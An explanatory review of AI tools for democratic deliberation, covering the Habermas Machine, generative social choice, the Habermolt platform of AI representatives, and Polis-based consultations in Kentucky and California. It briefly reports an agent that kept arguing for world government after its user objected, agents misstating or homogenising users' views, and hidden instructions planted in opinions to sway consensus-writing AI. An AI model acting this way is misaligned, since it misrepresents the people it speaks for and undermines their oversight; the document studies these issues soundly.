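In their 2026 discussion, Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not be a shared conclusion. A group can agree on a list of its disagreements, which could become the agenda for a later vote. They also say that the machine's statements are proposals for people to accept or reject, and that it is not meant to produce binding policies by itself. This is a reasonable defence of how a council might use the machine. But the researchers trained it to write statements that people endorse, so a frank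 account of a disagreement will reach the group only if the second model predicts that people will rank it highly.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine gives humans a secondary role in the process. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, criticise the wider habit of treating political problems as technical ones. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts that the results are statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

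Some of this criticism applies to private mediation in general. People who write alone to a mediator can be franker, because the other participants won't judge them and a confident speaker can't talk over them. But they also don't find out that an opponent is likeable or has a sick relative. Tessler and colleagues accept that this could matter after the discussion ends, because people who don't trust each other may fail to carry out a policy they have all endorsed.

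Zaghouani proposes letting participants contest how the machine represents them. Each clause in a statement would link to the opinions that probably influenced it. To test a link, the software would remove one person's opinion, rewrite the clause and check whether it changed. Participants could challenge up to three clauses in a round, and people with rare views could challenge more. The 2024 version already allows critiques, but participants cannot easily tell whether theirs had any effect.

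### Good wording or shared reasoning

Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that the approval ratings can be interpreted in two ways. The participants may have understood each other's reasons and reached common ground, or the machine may have found wording everyone could accept without changing anyone's mind.

Flechtner would separate these with the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists have used in citizens' assemblies. Before and after a discussion, each participant rates a few dozen considerations, such as the importance of preserving an old bridge, and ranks several policies. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their policy rankings are, each as a correlation. The index depends on the gap between the two:

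index = 1 − 2 × (average gap over all pairs)

Suppose two neighbours give similar ratings to the considerations (a correlation of 0.8) but rank the policies quite differently (0.2). The gap is 0.6 and the index is −0.2. If a discussion helps them see that their shared concerns support similar policies, and the policy correlation rises to 0.6, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the index rises to 0.6. Two opponents with a correlation of −0.5 on both would score a perfect 1, because the index measures whether people's disagreement about policy matches their disagreement about reasons, not how much they agree.

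Flechtner reports on 1,980 simulated sessions of five AI agents each, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 combinations of models from around the end of 2025. In two-thirds of the sessions the agents held a discussion, and in the rest they only answered the survey twice. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as those in a human comparison group, scoring 2.94 against 2.98 on a four-point scale. But even when the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the index rose by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. It fell on some ethically contested topics, including Swiss healthcare reform.

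The AI groups also started with about a third of the human groups' diversity of opinion. In a smaller pilot, Flechtner gave the agents viewpoints from real participants. This made the AI groups more diverse than the human ones, but the index still did not improve.

These experiments did not test the Habermas Machine, which takes its opinions and critiques from real people who disagree and does not have AI agents debate each other. The low scores are better evidence against replacing citizens with AI than against using AI to write down what citizens think. Flechtner acknowledges that the machine's results may be right and calls them underdetermined, meaning that they fit both interpretations.

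The existing evidence is slightly against the idea that the machine's effect comes only from wording, because people's views on the issues changed as well as their ratings of the statements. But a person can move towards the majority view without understanding the reasons for it. A direct test would calculate the index before and after people use the machine, and compare the change with that in a group that talks face to face.

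### Larger groups, misread people and dishonest answers

The researchers tested the machine only on groups of up to five people, which a human mediator can also manage. Modern LLMs can process a thousand opinions at once, so the technical limit on group size is disappearing. Tessler and colleagues worry that a statement acceptable to a thousand people could be short and bland, and that it would be hard to check whether the machine had invented some of the opinions behind it.

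They suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of common ground for each table. It would then combine these statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results. People could check whether each combined statement still reflected those below it.

However, layers could disadvantage scattered minorities. Suppose one person at each of 100 tables uses a wheelchair and objects to closing the main street. If the first round of statements leaves out the objection because only one person at each table raised it, the later rounds will never include it, even though 100 people share it. If those 100 people sat together at ten tables, their objection would be hard to miss.

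The machine may also be less accurate for some people than for others, because LLMs can be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Tessler and colleagues compare this to a confusing ballot paper, which makes an election unfair even if officials count every vote correctly. One remedy would be to show people their predicted rankings and let them correct mistakes. The fifth person in the voting-age example could then have told the machine that they preferred A.

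The machine also relies on people ranking statements honestly. Rankings limit the benefit of exaggeration, because however much a person claims to hate a statement, they can only rank it last. But falsely ranking a compromise last can still work as a tactic. Suppose the two people who want votes at 16 in all elections pretend that they would rather keep the age at 18 than accept the compromise, B. A now beats C 3-2, C beats B 4-1 and B beats A 3-2. No statement beats all the others, and the Schulze method produces a tie between A and C. Instead of a certain compromise, the two now have an even chance of getting their favourite or the outcome they actually like least.

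Participants could cheat in the simulated election only through what they write, and they could not be sure how the model would interpret it. That makes cheating harder to plan, but also harder to detect. Participants in the experiments had little reason to try, since no law depended on the result. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would still act in good faith if the political stakes were real, and who should train and run the system.

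### Guarantees for minorities

The minority weight of 0.36 is an average over many discussions, so it does not guarantee a minority any influence in a particular discussion. The Schulze method does not protect minorities either. If three people out of five prefer a one-sided statement to every alternative, it wins each comparison 3-2, no matter how much the other two dislike it.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes voting rules that would guarantee minorities some influence in every discussion. A group's power to block outcomes should match its size, an idea known as the proportional veto core. Two people out of five could together rule out about six of the machine's sixteen statements. They could block the one-sided statement if it was among the six they liked least, but could not force their own favourite on the other three.

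#### Generative social choice

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses an LLM to produce a small set of statements instead of a single one. The set represents groups in proportion to their size. If 100 people answer a survey and a council wants five statements, each statement should represent 20 people, so a view that 60 people share would normally get three statements and one that 20 people share would get one.

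The process builds the set one statement at a time. It looks for a statement and a group of 20 people that make the group's least satisfied member as happy as possible with the statement. It adds that statement to the set, removes those 20 people, and repeats the search among the other 80.

Fish and colleagues prove that the result meets a condition they call balanced justified representation. With *n* people and *k* statements, the process assigns each person to one statement, with the same number of people per statement. If at least *n*/*k* people, here 20, would all rate some possible statement at, say, 5 or higher, then at least one of them must be assigned a statement that they rate at 5 or higher. The process therefore cannot completely ignore a large, like-minded group, though this does not guarantee that every member will be happy.

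The researchers tried the process on abortion, where a single consensus statement would probably be vague. They collected the views of 100 US residents, produced five statements and showed them to a new sample of 100. They then matched each person in the new sample to one of the statements, in equal groups. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well".

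The proof assumes that the LLM predicts people's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In tests, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings really differed, it ordered them correctly 87% of the time. Flechtner doubts that LLMs can predict preferences well on contested topics, but these fairly good figures come from a survey on abortion.

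Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, prove a version that allows for such mistakes, in which the guarantee weakens gradually as the predictions get worse. They also limit the total number of words. Suppose nine people hold one opinion, a tenth person holds the opposite, and the summary can have 100 words. Their rule would give 90 words to the nine people's opinion and ten to the other. Giving each opinion ten words would cover both but make them look equally common.

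*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes generative social choice as the only method at the time with a provable guarantee of representation. Its drawback is that the five statements it produces may contradict each other. A council that wants to know what residents think about abortion clinics would learn more from those five statements than from one compromise. The Habermas Machine's approach is more useful for two neighbours who need to sign an agreement about a shared driveway, because they need a single text.

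## Habermolt and AI representatives that deliberate for absent people

Habermolt is a public website on which AI agents debate political and social questions on behalf of their users. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built it during a research fellowship. By May 2026 it had 159 agents, 140 debates and 2,404 opinions, according to the technical report *Habermolt*. An agent can state its user's opinion and rank proposals while the user is asleep. The user can correct both afterwards, but only eight of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through a site-hosted agent had ever revised one.

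### From mediator to representative

People who use the Habermas Machine still have to write opinions and criticise drafts themselves. If a town used it to discuss a new car park, participation would be limited mainly by how many residents were willing to give up an evening. An AI representative removes that limit by taking part for the residents who stay at home. But the group then hears a prediction of those residents' views, whereas a mediator like the Habermas Machine works from opinions that participants wrote themselves.

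*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) opposes this step. It argues that AI should help citizens express their views and understand one another's, but not speak for them, partly because communities need to verify that a message represents their members. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, reply that they don't want to replace anyone who is already in the room. They want AI to represent people who now miss decisions altogether, such as tenants absent from a committee meeting about a rent increase. This is a good answer if the tenants would otherwise have no say, but a weaker one if the committee stops inviting them because their agents are easier to convene.

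### What counts as a good digital representative

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent is a good digital representative if it leads the group to an outcome equivalent to the one the absent person's own participation would have produced. This differs from the more obvious test of whether the agent says what that person would have said.

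Suppose five neighbours are planning a bicycle shed, and one who is away would have written two blunt sentences asking for a ramp. An agent represents her well if it gets the ramp by writing a polite paragraph that sounds nothing like her, and badly if it copies her style perfectly but forgets the ramp.

To measure this, the researchers give each member of the group a payoff, which is a number for how well the final decision suits that member. The agent's error is then:

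error = gap between the expected payoffs with the person and the expected payoffs with the agent

The full definition takes the largest error across all procedures the group might use, because an agent that does well under one voting rule could do badly under another.

The researchers tested the idea on records of 1,662 discussions from the Habermas Machine project, involving 2,290 people in the UK. They used about 80% of the discussions to train language models to write a participant's critique of the machine's draft statement, given the draft and that person's opinion. In the other discussions, they replaced real critiques with the models' critiques, had the machine revise its statement again, and compared the results. With the trained models, the expected payoffs fell little or not at all, even when the models replaced everyone's critiques. Untrained models did significantly worse.

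One participant, for example, had accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model produced a response with the same point, while the smaller one produced only agreement with the draft and praise for its nuance.

The models had an easier job than a full representative would, because real people had already written their opinions on the exact question and the models only had to react to a draft. Another model estimated the payoffs, and nobody asked the participants whether they accepted the new statements. The machine also tended to leave unusual critiques out of the group statement, so an agent could misstate a lone objector's view and still pass the test. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulations that help people design better procedures, and do not recommend them as substitutes for human accountability.

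### Augmented democracy

The idea of a personal voting agent is older than today's chatbots. In 2018 César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen trains a software agent to help them take part in decisions on individual policies. In an election, a voter who likes one candidate's health policy and another's tax policy has to give up one of them, while an agent could support both policies.

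Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) ran an early test with LLMs in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. They used 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, made by 267 volunteers on a website from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half from characteristics such as age, education, location and political leaning.

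Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Meta's Llama 2, was right 77% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70%. The models also beat a "bundle rule" in 21 of 24 comparisons. This rule assumes that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's.

The models' predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with all 267. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%.

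A voter has more reason than a pollster to worry about errors in individual predictions. In the main test, two 26-year-old liberal men from Rio de Janeiro with master's degrees would have received the same predictions, even if they disagreed completely about privatisation. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without. Some also changed their answers when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that LLMs were not ready for a full system of this kind.

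Researchers have since moved on to modelling organisations. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) builds agents for individual Swiss lawmakers from their parliamentary records and combines these agents into "digital twins" of their parties.

### One user's agent, step by step

Unlike these studies, Habermolt lets people see and correct what an agent does in their name. Suppose Ana, who has two teenagers, signs up.

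1. Her agent interviews her in a chat and saves what it learns about her values in a text document, its memory.
2. Ana chooses how often the agent should look for new debates. On that schedule, it joins those for which it judges its memory of her to be sufficient. She can also send it to a particular debate, in which case it first interviews her about the topic.
3. The agent writes her opinion in two to four sentences. Its instructions tell it to start with a clear claim and avoid hedges such as "however". If its memory gives no clear signal, it should admit that it has no clear position.
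4. It reads the other agents' opinions and may propose a statement for the group. It then ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner from the agents' rankings.
5. Once a week Ana gets an email about one of her agent's recent actions. An LLM chooses the action most likely to misrepresent her, and a link takes her to a page where she can edit the opinion, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it.

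The interview in step 1 already affects the result. Low and Duys describe a debate on banning social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards a ban after answering a question about children's mental health, but against it after one about whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Ana would probably recognise either opinion as her own, so she might not notice that the agent's choice of question had influenced it.

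The weekly email can also fail to highlight errors in the agent's memory of Ana, because the LLM checks each action against that memory. If the memory wrongly records that she wants a ban, an opinion in favour of one will look accurate and is unlikely to appear at the top of her email.

Debates have no fixed end, so new statements can arrive after Ana's agent has submitted its ranking. The platform then inserts each new statement in the middle of her list, and the agent can move it on a later visit. Until then, Ana's vote includes a ranking for a statement that neither she nor her agent has assessed.

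### How similar the agents' opinions were

If agents represent different people faithfully, their opinions should usually differ. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity. As in the Habermas Machine study, software turns each opinion into a list of numbers. Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow, and the arrows of texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. For two opinions *a* and *b*:

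similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. If the lists were just (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity within a debate | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
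| Alone, from its memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| Alone, hosted outside Habermolt | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Agents that acted alone wrote opinions that were more alike than those of agents that had just interviewed their users. In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions in a debate began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". The researchers suspect that the agents were expressing the language model's usual view of a topic instead of the user's.

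Users can run agents outside Habermolt on other models and with other instructions, and these agents' opinions were just as similar. That makes it less likely that a single model or set of instructions caused the problem.

The comparison with interviews is weaker because it rests on 33 opinions. People who do an interview about a topic may also have more unusual views on it than those who leave everything to the agent. And if 54 people agree with one another, their agents should agree too, so similar opinions don't necessarily show error. It would be more informative to interview a random half of the users before a debate, then ask everyone how well the agent's opinion matched their own.

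Agents with longer profiles of their users wrote opinions that were slightly more similar to others in the debate, with a correlation of +0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. This may be because people with long profiles resemble one another.

A much larger experiment also found that extra information helped less than one might expect. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave LLMs people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the resulting twins with the same people in 19 new studies. The twins scored 74.8%, where 100% is a perfect match. Models given only 14 basic facts, such as age, income and party, scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The long profiles helped somewhat in telling people apart. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the basic facts, but both figures are low for a system that might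 vote on someone's behalf.

### Statements people recognise and statements a council could use

A group statement should reflect its members' views and be specific enough to act on. The Habermolt team compared ten ways of producing a statement, using the opinions from ten real debates. Two LLMs, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, did all the scoring. For each agent, they judged whether a statement represented the agent's user better than a plain AI summary of all the opinions did. They also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a bare principle, such as a call for ethical AI, to 5 for text that reads like existing legislation.

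| Method | Preferred to the plain summary (OpenAI judge / Anthropic judge) | Actionability (OpenAI judge / Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own procedure | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One AI call with instructions to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| The plain summary | 50% / 50% by definition | 1.8 / 1.4 |

*Habermolt* concludes that the two aims conflict, because a statement that names an institution and a deadline gives people more to object to. Low and Duys compare their procedure to a popularity contest that bland statements tend to win. The agents are instructed to rank vague statements low, but Habermolt's winning statements still scored only about 2 for actionability, which means they gave a general direction with no details.

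However, the conflict depends heavily on which judge one believes. The OpenAI model rated the specific statements as representing people much worse than the plain summary did, while the Anthropic model rated them much better than the summary and almost as good as Habermolt's own statements. If the Anthropic model was closer to the truth, a council could get much more usable statements with little loss of representation. No users took part in the scoring, and asking them would be the best way to find out.

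### Few users corrected their agents

Some opinions did need correcting. In a set of 12 exchanges, users told their agents what was wrong. They often softened claims that were too strong, as when one user changed AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The agents' instructions banned hedging, which may have contributed to such errors. Other users added a point the agent had left out, and one complained of not knowing what the text meant. Nine of the exchanges ended with a saved revision. In one of the others, the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but still favoured world government, and the user gave up.

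A correction usually updates the agent's memory, so it improves later opinions but doesn't change those in earlier debates. If Ana's agent has argued for a social media ban in six debates and she corrects one of them, the other five stay as they are until she finds and edits each one. The more active an agent is, the more work it takes to undo a mistake. The platform also has no way to distinguish correcting an error from a change of mind. If Ana has changed her mind, the old opinions were accurate when the agent wrote them, and she might want to leave them alone.

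#### Satisfied, inattentive or indifferent

Users may have made few revisions because most were satisfied, and evidence from another study makes this plausible. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans divided budgets between AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent in their place, and giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately.

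But people can be satisfied with an agent that misrepresents their preferences. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that expressed their preferences about household energy. Most came to feel well represented. When the people and their agents then separately answered the same new questions, the agents matched their people with mixed success, and they were more alike and more decisive than the people were. Fell argues that helping to build an agent can make people trust it too much. The study is small, but Habermolt users also help shape their agents, through interviews and an editable memory, so they may trust them too much for the same reason.

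Habermolt users also can't be satisfied with opinions they have never read. The platform held about 15 opinions per agent, and the weekly email draws attention to one action at a time. About half of the recorded complaints followed a single reminder the team sent about opinions it considered risky. This suggests some people had errors to fix but did not look for them until prompted, though it can't show how common such errors were.

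Getting people to check their representative's opinion might not be enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who supervised AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests, inspected the results and believed they had checked enough, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. A misstated opinion may be easier to spot than a bug, since people know their own views. An omission is harder to spot, because Ana would have to remember a point that isn't on the page.

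Low and Duys favour the simpler explanation that people don't bother to check an agent if the debate will not change anything. No authority had promised to act on Habermolt's results, so a user had little reason to spend ten minutes correcting an opinion about world government. On this view, people would check their agent more carefully if it were voting on their rent.

Inattention and low stakes probably both contributed, and satisfaction is the least supported of the three explanations. A housing association could test the effect of stakes by giving agents a binding vote on a small repair budget in some buildings and an advisory vote in others. If stakes matter, tenants whose agents have a binding vote should correct them more often. The association could also pay a random sample of tenants to read everything their agents had written and mark the mistakes, which would show whether tenants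 who made no corrections had anything to correct.

Until someone runs such a test, the eight-in-91 result applies only to one small experiment. The users chose to join the site, which was deliberately made to look like a meme, with lobsters, according to the *Habermolt* entry in a directory of civic technology. These users may have been more curious about AI than the average citizen, or less serious about the debates.

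### Unequal agents and missing people

Even if every agent were accurate, some could have more influence than others. Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 budget debates between agents that represented invented people. An agent pulled the result closer to its person's wishes if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. Agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those on Mistral Large had the least. If citizens brought their own agents to a real budget debate, someone who knew these tactics or could afford a better model would have an advantage.

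Habermolt's format limits some of these effects because each agent contributes one ranking to a debate. Low and Duys acknowledge that people could still send several agents or exaggerate an agent's position to sway the result. An opinion could also contain hidden instructions to the software that reads it. Gudiño-Rosero studies such attacks on AI systems that write consensus statements and finds that training a model to reason in a structured way makes it more resistant.

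People also lose something by sending an agent instead of taking part. In the experiment with 746 participants, people's own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent went for them. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that arguing with others changes minds. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for joining in, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Almost none of the gap between joining in and sending an agent was explained by how accurately participants thought the agent had represented them, so people seem to value taking part for other reasons. However, those who joined in were talking with four AIs. When the researchers asked participants to compare sending an agent with joining a discussion among humans, they split evenly.

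Low and Duys concede that predicting what someone would prefer falls far short of having a mandate to act for them. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) want the people a simulation portrays not only to consent but also to help choose its scenarios and what it measures, and to have a formal way to contest the results. Habermolt partly meets these conditions by giving users control over their own agent's words. But if a landlord set the question for a tenants' debate and offered only two sizes of rent increase, a tenant could correct every sentence her agent wrote and still have no way to propose a freeze.

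## Public consultations that governments sorted with AI

Public bodies in Taiwan, Kentucky and California asked people for ideas and used software to make sense of the replies, whereas no authority had promised to act on Habermolt's debates. The 2025 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, drew 7,890 people, while the county's public meetings usually attract fewer than 200 (NACo County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*). It is still hard to find a decision that any of the American consultations clearly changed.

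### Polis and its origin in Taiwan

Volunteer programmers and Taiwan's government set up a consultation process called vTaiwan after the 2014 student protests. Its best-known case, in 2015, was about how to regulate Uber, whose drivers competed with licensed taxis. Members of the public voted on one another's statements using an online tool called Polis, and officials, taxi drivers and Uber then discussed the results at a meeting broadcast online. The next year the government allowed app-based taxi services with licensed drivers. The new rules reflected several points participants had agreed on, although the government had no legal duty to adopt those points.

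Polis works in five steps:

1. The organiser asks an open question and adds some statements to start the conversation.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements of their own but can't reply to other people's, which makes it harder to start a quarrel.
3. Software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses a statistical method called principal component analysis to draw a map on which people who vote alike are close together.
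4. It divides the people on the map into a few groups.
5. It looks for statements that all the groups support.

For the last step, Polis estimates each group's support for a statement and multiplies the estimates together. If *A* people in a group agree and *N* people in it have voted, the estimate is:

support = (*A* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

The added numbers stop a statement with a single favourable vote from scoring 100%. Suppose a town has one group of 80 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

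| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build more parking | 76 of 80 agree | 4 of 20 agree | 80% | 0.21 |
| Improve street lighting | 56 of 80 agree | 16 of 20 agree | 72% | 0.54 |

Parking is more popular overall, but lighting scores higher because both groups support it. This scoring protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form a group. Hospital cleaners who need a bus at 2 a.m. might be scattered across both groups, and their request could get little support in each.

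Polis doesn't need an LLM for any of this, because it analyses the votes without interpreting the text. About 2,000 people in Bowling Green had already used it in 2018, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*. But people still had to read and sort the statements, which Darshana Narayanan, a founding member of the project, called "painful, laborious" work in Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*. Narayanan said LLMs could do it faster than any human could.

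### Bowling Green's 3,940 ideas

Warren County, which includes Bowling Green, has about 150,000 people and expects to have 233,000 by 2050. Doug Gorman, the elected head of its government, wanted a 25-year plan for this growth. In February and March 2025 a local consultancy, InnoEngine, ran "What Could BG Be?", an online consultation on Polis. Google's Jigsaw unit supplied Sensemaker, a set of tools that uses Google's Gemini models to sort and summarise the results.

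Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* describes how Sensemaker prompts Gemini to identify topics and subtopics and assign each statement to them. Gemini then summarises the statements in each subtopic and writes an overview from those summaries. Sensemaker uses the vote counts to find areas of agreement and disagreement. A mistake in assigning statements can affect the later steps. If Gemini files an idea for a bus to the hospital only under transport, the healthcare summary will leave it out.

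Residents voted 1,034,868 times on 3,940 ideas, which Sensemaker sorted into 12 topics and 70 subtopics (WNKY's *What Could BG Be?*). The average participant voted on about 131 ideas, or roughly 3% of the total. Each idea received about 263 votes on average, enough to roughly measure its popularity among participants.

Gorman was struck by how much people agreed, saying in Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* that well over half the ideas had an agreement rate above 80%. But people can agree with an idea on Polis without giving anything up, and some of the priorities conflict, as Woodruff and Carlson point out in *How a Kentucky community is using AI*. They interviewed a homeowner who wants more affordable housing and a dairy farmer who worries that new housing, roads and schools are taking the productive land around her. If 80% of voters want more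 homes and 80% want to protect farmland, at least 60% want both, and the county still has to decide what to do with a particular field.

#### From the ideas to a plan

People wrote the recommendations. Before the consultation, around 100 local leaders and other volunteers had formed eight groups on subjects such as housing and tourism. They supplied some of the first statements for Polis, and afterwards they reviewed the results and wrote reports. InnoEngine combined the reports into the nine priorities of Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which the initiative presented to the county's governing body in April 2026.

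Most of the priorities are broad, such as "weaving wellness into every area of our lives". The more specific ones include developing the riverfront and building an indoor sports complex. The county had held many planning sessions about the riverfront before the consultation. Gorman told NACo County News that the results had confirmed the riverfront as a priority, and that the county was also exploring an amphitheatre there because of the feedback. He has also used the results to open talks with the federal government about funding.

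The consultation may have its largest effect later, through the county's comprehensive plan, which guides decisions about land use. The planning commission has re-sorted the votes to fit the plan's categories. Staff are drafting goals with members of the volunteer groups and have scheduled more meetings and surveys for the second half of 2026. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the plan's expected completion date.

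### Engaged California

California modelled its programme, Engaged California, on Taiwan's, and Audrey Tang advises it. The first pilot was for people affected by the Eaton and Palisades fires, which destroyed parts of greater Los Angeles in January 2025. More than 900 took part, according to an opinion piece by the programme's leaders in the Miami Herald.

Between March and mid-May 2025, participants rated the importance of ten topics that the organisers had chosen, and wrote 1,289 comments. Staff used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look for themes. According to Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA*, staff tried several prompt wordings and focused on the answers that came up often across them. This reduces the effect of any one prompt, but it could filter out a rare concern that appeared in the model's answers only once.

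Experts and community leaders, with help from generative AI, then turned the comments into 19 policy options. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* reports that these options drew 1,504 further comments and replies and 3,977 votes, or about 209 votes per option. Burying power lines was the most popular, with 92% average support.

The experts and the AI had considerable influence because they wrote the options. One option was called "Increased housing density and expedited permits", though residents had disagreed sharply about density in their comments. A resident who wanted a quick permit to rebuild a house but didn't want an apartment block next door had no good way to vote on it. The published account credits the experts and the AI jointly, so readers can't tell which of them combined the two ideas.

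#### Actions that came before the vote

The state lists many official actions under the heading "How we're responding to community needs". For power lines, it cites an executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in March 2025. The consultation had only begun that month and nobody had voted on the options, so the vote cannot have caused the order. Other listed actions, such as faster permit reviews and fee waivers, might also have happened without the consultation. The programme's leaders wrote in the Miami Herald that the plan was "now visibly shaping decisions", but the state's list does not show what officials would have done otherwise.

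A second pilot collected more than 2,500 ideas from over 1,450 state employees. In May 2026 the state opened the programme to every Californian, asking how AI was affecting their work and what the government should do about it. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes two phases: a questionnaire for anyone who signs up, then live discussions among a smaller group chosen to reflect the state's workforce. According to Government Technology, staff use an LLM to ask questions about the comments in plain language, and later to sort the comments for the final report. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that over 2,700 people gave their views on AI, which is fewer than one in 10,000 Californians.

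Newsom signed an executive order on AI and jobs on 21 May, two weeks after the questionnaire opened and six weeks before it closed. The Office of Governor Newsom (2026) said the results would "help inform" the work the order started. They could still affect how agencies carry out the order, but its text was final before most of the consultation had taken place.

### How people's values can get lost

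#### The people who answer

Everyone in the Polis vote and the California questionnaire chose to take part. The 7,890 people who joined in Bowling Green were about 5% of the county's population, far more than a public meeting attracts. Google Cloud compares the turnout to one in ten of the city's residents, but the whole county could join. Volunteers looked for participants at soup kitchens, international groceries and a college basketball game, and brought tablets to areas with less internet access. This probably widened the range of people who answered, but the votes were anonymous, so it is harder to check who took part.

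Language may have been another barrier. Pupils in the county's public schools speak more than 100 languages. The organisers handed out multilingual publicity, but Jigsaw had built and tested Sensemaker for English. LLMs can help with language barriers by making official language easier to understand. Sharoff describes a European project that found 92% to 96% of sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying for people such as migrants or those with intellectual disabilities.

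Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, recommends selecting participants at random where possible and offering them payment or childcare. He works with Carnegie California, a partner in the programme, and is broadly favourable to the programme, but he considers short written exchanges like those in the fire pilot generally insufficient for decisions with difficult trade-offs. The live discussions in 2026 address part of this criticism.

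#### The categories

Warren County's ideas went through three sets of categories: Sensemaker's topics, the volunteers' eight groups and the planning commission's headings. Sensemaker's topics included the environment, public safety, and food and agriculture, but the volunteers didn't give any of these its own group. They did create one for storytelling, and the first priority in the county's plan is to tell the area's story with "oneness". Farmland appears within a broader priority on land use. The volunteers may have had good reasons, but a farming group would have made it easier for a resident who voted to save farmland to trace that vote into the plan.

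#### The summaries

*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which opposes letting AI speak for absent citizens, cites research showing that LLM summaries systematically underrepresent minority views. The summaries can also change with the order of the comments. An organiser could easily test for this by shuffling the comments, running the model again and comparing the results.

A better audit would compare the AI's sorting with that of people who had read every comment. Suppose two readers agree that 40 of the 1,289 Los Angeles comments ask for help for renters. The AI puts 50 comments in that category, and 30 of them belong there. It has found 75% of the relevant comments (30 of 40), and 40% of the comments it put in the category don't belong there (20 of 50). The auditors would then need to check whether the ten comments the AI missed had something in common, such as being written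 in Spanish.

Neither Jigsaw's guide nor Engaged California's account of its method reports such a comparison. Jigsaw instead cites a survey in which 90% of local leaders said they understood the community's wishes better and estimated that the report had saved them an average of 28 days of work. Those are real benefits if the report was accurate, but a leader who hasn't read the 3,940 ideas can't easily notice what it left out. The staff member in Everett who corrected ChatGPT's summary of public comments could do so because there were only 29 to read.

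Outsiders could do an audit in California because the state has published all the comments from the first phase of the fire pilot (Engaged California's *Agenda setting for LA wildfires recovery*).

### Supporting citizens' reasoning, and getting officials to respond

Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should help citizens reason and leave the conclusions to them. People who discuss an issue may learn something, change their minds or come to respect an opponent, and they lose these benefits if a machine does the discussing. The researchers also warn that people who regularly let an LLM form their opinions may become worse at forming their own.

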